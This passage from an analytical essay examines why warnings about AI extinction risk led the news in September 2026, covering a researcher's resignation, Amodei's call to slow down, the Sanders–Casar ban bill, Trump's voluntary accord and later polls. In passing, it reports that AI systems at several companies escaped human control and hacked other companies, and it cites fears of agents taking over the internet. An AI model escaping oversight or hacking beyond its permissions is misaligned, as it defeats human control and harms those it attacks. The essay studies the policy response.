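The industry had started calling for restraint before September. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) traces the calls back to early June, when Anthropic proposed slowing or suspending development. In late July, Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of development. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped human control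 and hacked into other companies.

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban, and noted that OpenAI released its new model, Astra, the same day. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites the summer's incidents. Coxon's resignation came five days later, so it can't have caused the announcement.

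Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, his post drew more than 125 million views. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, so he could say he had nothing to gain from making the company look powerful.

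Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as putting the risk at more than 10% within a decade and admitting that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Both men said that existing models could not cause extinction. Coxon thought the worst these models could do was damage infrastructure by hacking.

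Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the ones in the summer's worst incident could take over the whole internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he now thought researchers could use the extra time.

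Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He said he did not want to halt technical progress.

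Altman and Musk agreed with him within hours. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among his supporters, while David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, questioned his motives.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six posts on his own social network. Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI taking over to the "Global Warming Scam" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president. That evening AI led the news on ABC and NBC. Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026), written for a conservative media-monitoring website, accused the networks of hysteria but confirmed that the top story was the same everywhere.

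Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that the next day Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, said the hoax Trump meant was the claim that everyone will be dead in ten years. On 16 September Johnson sent the House home a day early for the election campaign. The Irish Times reported that members of both chambers looked worried in front of the cameras that week, but it also quoted Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, who doubted that his colleagues could deal with AI because many of them "can't even spell it". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the alarm was an attempt to influence the midterms.

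On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence instead of restraining it. The next day Sanders and Casar presented the text of their bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Congress that had failed to agree even on much milder rules, and noted that several possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed to publish their own plans.

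On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process.

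Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out, does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. Basu (2026) argues in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official answer to the summer's failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

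Kingdon's account fits this outcome well. The incidents had supplied a problem, and Sanders and Amodei had supplied proposals, but the president and the House leadership opposed new laws. They could accept only the part of Amodei's plan in which companies would admit outside evaluators voluntarily, and that part went ahead.

### Four causes that came together

This warning may have succeeded where earlier ones failed largely because of the summer's incidents. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, a report from a conference of AI insiders that October, says that the worst incident reached ordinary people as well as worrying people at the companies. But that incident happened in July, and the story took over the evening news only in mid-September. If the incident alone had been enough, we would expect coverage to have peaked sooner. People may have needed someone to explain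 what it meant.

News about AI's capabilities is another possible explanation. Astra came out five days before Coxon's post, and both Coxon and Amodei cited rapid progress as a reason for alarm. Someone who had watched AI improve all year might take a warning more seriously than they would have in 2023. But striking new models had also come out before most of the earlier warnings.

Coxon's insider status probably helped, since he had worked on the technology and gave up money to speak. Hubinger's reply made the claim harder to dismiss as one man's grievance. But earlier actions by insiders had not kept extinction among the public's priorities. The heads of the leading companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and, as Mint notes, other researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety.

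With the midterms eight weeks away, politicians wanted subjects to campaign on, and data centres were already unpopular. The warning came from a researcher and then from businesspeople, so the order of events doesn't support Blanche's accusation, which assumes that Democrats invented the alarm. The election could still have made reporters and candidates quicker to pick up the warning. It also gave members of Congress a reason to leave Washington before voting on anything.

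Attention also rose outside the United States. By 14 September the UN Security Council was planning a meeting on AI, the UN's human rights chief had called for urgent action, and King Charles III was preparing to host AI companies in Scotland. An American election can't directly explain these reactions, but they followed American news, so they aren't independent evidence.

All four conditions held at once in 2026, so this case alone can't show which of them mattered or whether all four were necessary. The burst of attention in 2023 involved famous insiders and exciting technology but no accident or imminent election, and it raised coverage without making extinction a priority. This suggests that the accident or the election made a difference in 2026, though one comparison is weak evidence. A daily count of news stories from July to October would help, because a jump in July would suggest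 that the incidents drew the attention, while no rise until 8 September would suggest that Coxon did. No such count seems to have been published.

Attention to the risk also attracts more attention. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate on AI, cites research suggesting that politicians and the leading news media influence each other. In September, the media covered Amodei's essay because they had already covered Coxon's post, and Trump's attempt to dismiss the subject gave the networks another reason to lead with it.

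### What the sequence suggests about the earlier neglect

Attention grew after AI agents did something alarming, although they had done little damage and killed nobody. This fits the view that people underrate dangers they have never seen. It also fits the view that the earlier neglect was justified, because sensible people pay more attention when the evidence gets stronger. The incidents were both a vivid example and new evidence, so what happened in September can't show which one people responded to.

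The evidence better supports the view that incentives keep elites quiet, at least as an explanation of officials' behavior. In the middle of the month no member of Congress could plausibly have been unaware of the warnings, yet the House went home early and the president chose an agreement that cost the companies almost nothing. It is less clear that fear of ridicule had kept executives silent until then. Altman and Musk backed Amodei within hours, as we would expect if they had been waiting for somebody else to go first. But all three had warned about AI before, and Altman had suggested slowing down in July. They seem to have been waiting for a chance to slow down together, as we would expect from the model of the race.

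The warnings also appealed to people's concern for themselves. Coxon said AI could kill "us all" within four years. If most people care mainly about harm to the living, this was the right way to reach them, and it may partly explain why older warnings about the distant future failed to do so. Nothing in these events suggests that officials had neglected humanity's replacement because they would welcome it. Trump wanted to encourage "superintelligence", but he seems to have liked the word mainly because it sounded better than "artificial". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he appeared not to know that it had a specific meaning.

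### After the alarm

People were still discussing extinction in late October. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic where people from the industry argued about slowing down, and says such concerns had only recently reached the public and policymakers. But they were not yet a priority for voters. In an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fewer than 1% called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Voters in a Gallup poll ranked them tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

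A month after September 11, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was their top concern. A month after AI extinction led the evening news, almost nobody put AI first in a poll that asked about a vote. The questions differed, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. The attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people on live television, while Coxon could offer only a forecast. Downs describes issues that rise to the top of the public's concerns and then sink. AI seems to have dominated the news for a few weeks without ever rising to the top.

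There are signs that coverage fell after September, though nobody appears to have measured it. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that the election dominated the news at the time. Specialists had meanwhile become more frightened. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people who fear such disasters expected them to take a few years longer.

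The report is also relevant to the idea that a warning shot doesn't stop a race. Two months after the heads of several leading companies agreed that AI was moving too fast, there was little sign that it had slowed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published version because it might have helped competitors. OpenAI paused training on Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it, showing that companies could hold back briefly. A lasting slowdown would have required the coordination that Amodei asked for.

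Few of the measures that governments and companies adopted in 2026 bound anyone.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Process for showing new models to the US government before release | Order signed in June, process in place by August | Voluntary for companies |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic | Promised 12 September | Company's own commitment |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September, text presented 23 September | Proposal |
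| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Voluntary, no penalties |
| Order replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal documents | 29 September | Binding on federal agencies |
| Local restrictions on data centres | Voters approved them in November | Binding where they passed |

The binding measures had little to do with extinction. One changed the terms the government uses, and the others restricted data centres. Those restrictions could in principle slow AI down, but they varied from outright bans to zoning requirements, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and companies can build elsewhere. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump also planned an "AI Force" and an official to lead federal policy on AI. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending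 oversight bills, but at the time the leaders sent members home instead.

The next window may open without another accident, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Sanders and Casar had said that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won. Trump can still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. The Cato Institute therefore expects stalemate in Washington and more activity in the states, whose legislatures considered over 1,000 bills on AI in their last two sessions. Cato opposes broad regulation and would not mind a stalemate, but the two-thirds requirement supports its forecast.

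The comparison with terrorism becomes less encouraging if no legislation passes while people still remember September. Concern about terrorism led to a new government department and a surveillance law, but by the end of November the alarm about AI had produced only promises that companies could drop when keeping them became inconvenient.

### Replacement in official language

Officials talked about extinction, loss of control and security much more than about replacement. The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and systems that hack by accident. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, a concern more about other countries than about AI itself. Johnson reduced the debate to whether everyone would be dead in ten years.

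Among official proposals, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* comes closest to addressing replacement. The summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence to include any AI system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. This definition covers a takeover that leaves people alive, but slow displacement doesn't require an AI system that plans it.

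Sanders came closer to describing slow displacement at his forum with Bannon. He said that AI might soon do anything better than people can, that it could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and that its makers were losing control of it. These are the main parts of the argument for slow displacement, but he presented them as separate dangers, along with loneliness, surveillance and the decline of reading. He did not say that people without work might also lose their influence over the government. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, responded more directly to the idea of a handover by defending human authority.

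That September, Trump gave the plainest description of replacement by any American official when he spoke of robots marching into cities and "getting rid of us all" in order to call the idea a hoax.
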